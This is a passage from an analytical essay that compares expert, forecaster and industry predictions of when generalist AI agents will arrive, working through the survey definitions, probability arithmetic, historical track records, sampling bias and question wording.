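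| Metaculus, general AI | July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters | Median October 2032 | Minimal agency, many kinds of task |
| Cybernews survey | October 2026, 103 researchers | 22% say AGI exists; another 44% expect it within five years | Many kinds of task, no agency needed |
| Scott Alexander | Undated | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Sustained agency, nearly any desk job |
| Demis Hassabis | Early 2026 | About 50% by 2030 | Sustained agency, nearly any task, judging by the abilities he lists |
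| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | Within a few years, possibly by 2027 | Unclear |
| Andrej Karpathy | 2025 | About a decade away | Sustained agency, nearly any task |

Some prominent sceptics give no date. LeCun objects to language models as a method, so he could be right even if a different method produced a general agent by 2031. Gary Marcus, by contrast, offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet in 2022 that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029.

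Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier. An Automated Coder would need sustained agency, but only in one field, so it doesn't belong in any of the six cells. It matters for general agents mainly because it could speed up AI research.

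### Which forecasts are about agents?

A system that only answered questions could meet the Cybernews definition, since people do many intellectual tasks by writing a reply. This may be one reason more than a fifth of the respondents thought AGI already existed. Metaculus's weaker question requires little more, because only the Atari game requires the system to act. The stronger question requires physical work, but assembling a model car is a single job with instructions. A sceptic could still reasonably deny that a system was a general agent if it passed every test in both questions.

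The AI Impacts definition of high-level machine intelligence is much more demanding. A machine that can do every task must be able to do the long ones, so it needs sustained agency. It must also do every task better and more cheaply than people, while a general agent would only have to match people trained for the work and could be expensive. A general agent could therefore arrive well before high-level machine intelligence. High-level machine intelligence could also arrive first, because the definition uses the plural "machines", so a large collection of specialised systems might meet it without any one of them being general.

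The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also worked to a stricter definition than the claim's, which is part of the reason its dates are late. Most people would call an agent general if it did office jobs as well as an ordinary new recruit, but such an agent would fall far short of the top tenth of surgeons' legal advisers, actuaries and architects.

None of these definitions requires a system to choose its own final goals, so they don't help forecast self-directed agency. Someone who takes "any notion of agency" to mean self-directed agency can accept every date in the table and still think a general agent is unlikely.

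### What a median of 2050 implies about 2031

A median date says when the chance reaches 50%, not how it is spread over the years before. The panel's two figures can still give a rough probability for 2031. The experts' 80% leaves a 20% chance that nothing qualifies by the end of 2099, which is 73 years after the end of 2026. If the chance is the same every year, then

P(by the end of 2031) = 1 − 0.2^(5/73) ≈ 10%.

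A constant chance of about 2.2% a year fits both published figures. It gives 41% by the end of 2050, close to the 40% (half of 80%) implied by the panel's own answers, and about a 10% chance by the end of 2031.

But the yearly chance need not be constant. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that current methods are enough to build a general agent. If they are, she expects one by the end of 2031 with 60% probability and by 2050 almost certainly. If they aren't, she gives it no chance by 2031 and one chance in six by 2050. Her overall probability is then 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% for 2031 and 0.4 + 0.6/6 = 50% for 2050. Her median is therefore 2050, even though she gives a general agent nearly one chance in four of arriving within five years.

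Another forecaster might be confident that the work will take about 24 years. If her forecast is a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of eight years, 2031 is 2.4 standard deviations before the centre, and she sees a less than 1% chance that the work will be finished by then. Both forecasters would write "2050" on a questionnaire that asked only for a median.

Forecasts often give a sizeable chance to the first few years even when their median date is much later. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when computers would first have subjective experience. The median probabilities were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050, though these are for consciousness, not agency. Alexander's dates are also lopsided, with 25% for 2027 and 50% for 2034. A straight line between those two points gives about 39% by the end of 2031.

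He thinks AI is, in one sense, already clever enough for most knowledge work, and that its remaining weaknesses, including a lack of agency, are shrinking quickly enough to disappear early in his forecast range. The later dates allow for obstacles such as a shortage of computing power around 2028, or notes turning out to be a poor substitute for continual learning. He keeps the years after 2045 for the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

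A panel's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. So a panel whose figures imply about 10% by 2031 may include many people who would say 1% and others who would say 40%.

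### Old predictions of human-level machines

The record of early optimists is poor. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Surveys of the time were more cautious. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Asked how long it would take computers to show intelligence at an adult human level, 1% said ten years, 17% said 20, 19% said 50, and 25%, the largest group, said more than 50.

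In 2006, researchers met at Dartmouth College to mark 50 years since the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, six chose the next ten years and were wrong. Three chose 11 to 25 years, a range that ends in 2031. More than four fifths said over 50 years or never.

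On the stronger reading of "truly generalist", anyone who predicted that no general agent would arrive within five years was right in every year from 1956 to 2021. Forecasters can't tell from this long record when it will end. People who made the same prediction about powered flight were right until about 1898, five years before the Wright brothers flew.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, asking respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers from the 170 people who replied were 2022, 2040 and 2075. No such machine existed in 2022, but that is only weak evidence against the forecast, because respondents had put the chance of one by then at just 10%.

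They were less good at predicting how progress would happen. Respondents could choose any number of approaches that might contribute most. About 48% chose cognitive science and 40% artificial neural networks, the technology behind every system in the table. Only 37% chose faster hardware and 36% large datasets, both of which proved essential.

Müller and Bostrom also mention that predictions of human-level AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. If that were still true, we would learn more from a new survey about how people answer surveys than about AI. Their own respondents' median was close to this, at 27 or 28 years ahead. The AI Impacts surveys have since departed from the pattern, with some forecasts longer and others shorter.

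| Survey | 50% date, every task | Years ahead | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The dates for occupations in 2022 and 2023 come from Sarma and colleagues, and the rest come mainly from Portfolio. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the date for every task moved 12 years closer. Metaculus forecasters moved even further. Their median for AGI was about 50 years away in 2020, according to TechBullion, and by early 2026 it was 2033.

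Barnett argued to Erdil that forecasters who keep revising in one direction should make the whole adjustment at once. That argument partly applies here, but three revisions are not many, and the large one followed the arrival of much better chatbots. Respondents may have already adjusted fully to that surprise, in which case the past revisions give no reason to expect more in the same direction.

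Some optimists have moved their dates later. Musk first predicted AGI by 2025, then by 2026, and in January 2026 narrowed it to the end of that year. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest.

### Too slow on tests, too fast on jobs

Forecasts about benchmarks are easier to check because many of their target dates have passed. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Superforecasters gave it 2.3% and experts in the field 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

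Any single outcome can surprise forecasters, but this was not the only surprise. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the newer panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. If the chance is the same each year for 15 years, that is about 6% in the first year. If the proof that Dwarkesh Patel describes holds up, this happened about a year after the panel began.

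Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found the same pattern more widely. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Many readers had accused Todd's own March 2025 article of repeating company hype. He concluded that it had correctly predicted that the main sources of progress would keep working, but that the capabilities it projected for the end of 2026 were too low.

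AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much worse impression of the optimists. By September 2026 this anonymous tracker had settled five of the 11 prominent predictions on its list, and four had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021
- Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
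- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The only success was the gold medal in mathematics.

The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. The tracker marks a prediction as failed even if it comes true only a month late, while Todd looks at how late it was. He finds that a good rule was to expect whatever company leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months. The tracker also selects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most.

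If Amodei meant that AGI might arrive by the end of 2027, he was looking two years ahead. Todd's rule would multiply those two years by up to three, giving a range from the end of 2027 to the end of 2031, just inside the window. But Todd derived the rule from forecasts about the next few months, and longer ones may not slip by the same proportion.

People have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would pass tests and overestimate how quickly it would take over work. On the tracker's list, the successful prediction was about a contest with a clear score, while the failed ones were about whole jobs, a whole industry's work or intelligence in general. Predictions about general agents are predictions about work, so the experts' failure to foresee the mathematics results doesn't show that they are equally wrong about agents. The gap between AI's scores in mathematics and its success on freelance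 projects is what we would expect if both tendencies were real.

Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few settled forecasts to check how well calibrated anyone is, meaning whether events a forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. No one has a record of correctly predicting general agents, because none has arrived. Success at predicting benchmark results is some evidence of good judgement, but that is a different and easier task.

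### Do companies exaggerate?

AI companies need investors, so they have a reason to say that AGI is close. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Fortune (2025) that businesses had made big investments that "have to pay off". He thinks that even the companies' warnings about danger help to draw attention. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of their expert panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

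Company leaders' incentive to exaggerate is a good reason not to rely on their forecasts alone, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong. Todd's comparison suggests that over 18 months the leaders were more accurate than the superforecasters, who had no such incentive. Company leaders also see models months before anyone else. This helps most with forecasts for the next year and much less with forecasts for 2031, which depend on future chips and discoveries.

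### Who answers the survey?

Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest AI Impacts survey on human-level AI replied, and they may differ from those who did not. According to the survey's report, the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the outlets used to find researchers' addresses. Researchers at those companies would probably have given earlier dates.

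Müller and Bostrom's survey got 72 of its 170 responses from people who had just attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. Their median date for an even chance was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. The widely quoted overall date of 2040 therefore depends heavily on the group most committed to building artificial general intelligence. Of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, 29 replied, and their median was 2050.

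Self-selection can have a much larger effect than a ten-year difference in a date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to an event at Harvard about the dangers of AI. Before it began, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similar was about 50%. AI researchers had given 5% in answer to a very similar question in 2023. The question wasn't about dates, and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the gap. Still, a forecast from volunteers at an AI event deserves little weight on its own.

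The Cybernews sample has only 103 researchers, so chance alone could move its main figures by eight or nine percentage points. Still, it shows that some researchers who think current methods are not enough don't think general AI is far away. Fifty-four said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 68 said that it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 19 must have said both. They either expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

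### Wording and arithmetic

In the table of AI Impacts surveys, the dates for occupations are hard to reconcile with the dates for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. Yet in the 2024 survey the date for occupations was 56 years later. Sarma and colleagues read the question about occupations as including the time needed to put the machines to work. The paper on the survey says the reason for the gap isn't clear, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

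The five-year estimate depends heavily on which answer is used. If the chance of arrival is the same every year from the date of the survey, a median of 2042 implies about an 18% chance in the five years to the end of 2031, assuming nothing arrives before those five years begin. A median of 2098, from the same survey, implies about 5%. People seem to picture something more futuristic, or think of more obstacles, when they imagine the last human job disappearing. Sarma and colleagues report that reframing the question can move the median by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

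The forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each person in the AI Impacts surveys gives three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps require judgement. Even choosing the mean over the median can make a large difference. It moves Müller and Bostrom's year for an even chance from 2040 to 2081, because the form let people choose any year up to 5000 and a few chose very distant ones.

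Readers can also mistake a forecast of experts' opinions for the probability of an event. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a slow, moderate or rapid scenario most closely matched AI progress. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. Reports of the result presented this as a 23% probability that the scenario would occur, and the Institute changed the wording in *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but who expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would have given the same answer as one who thought rapid progress quite likely.
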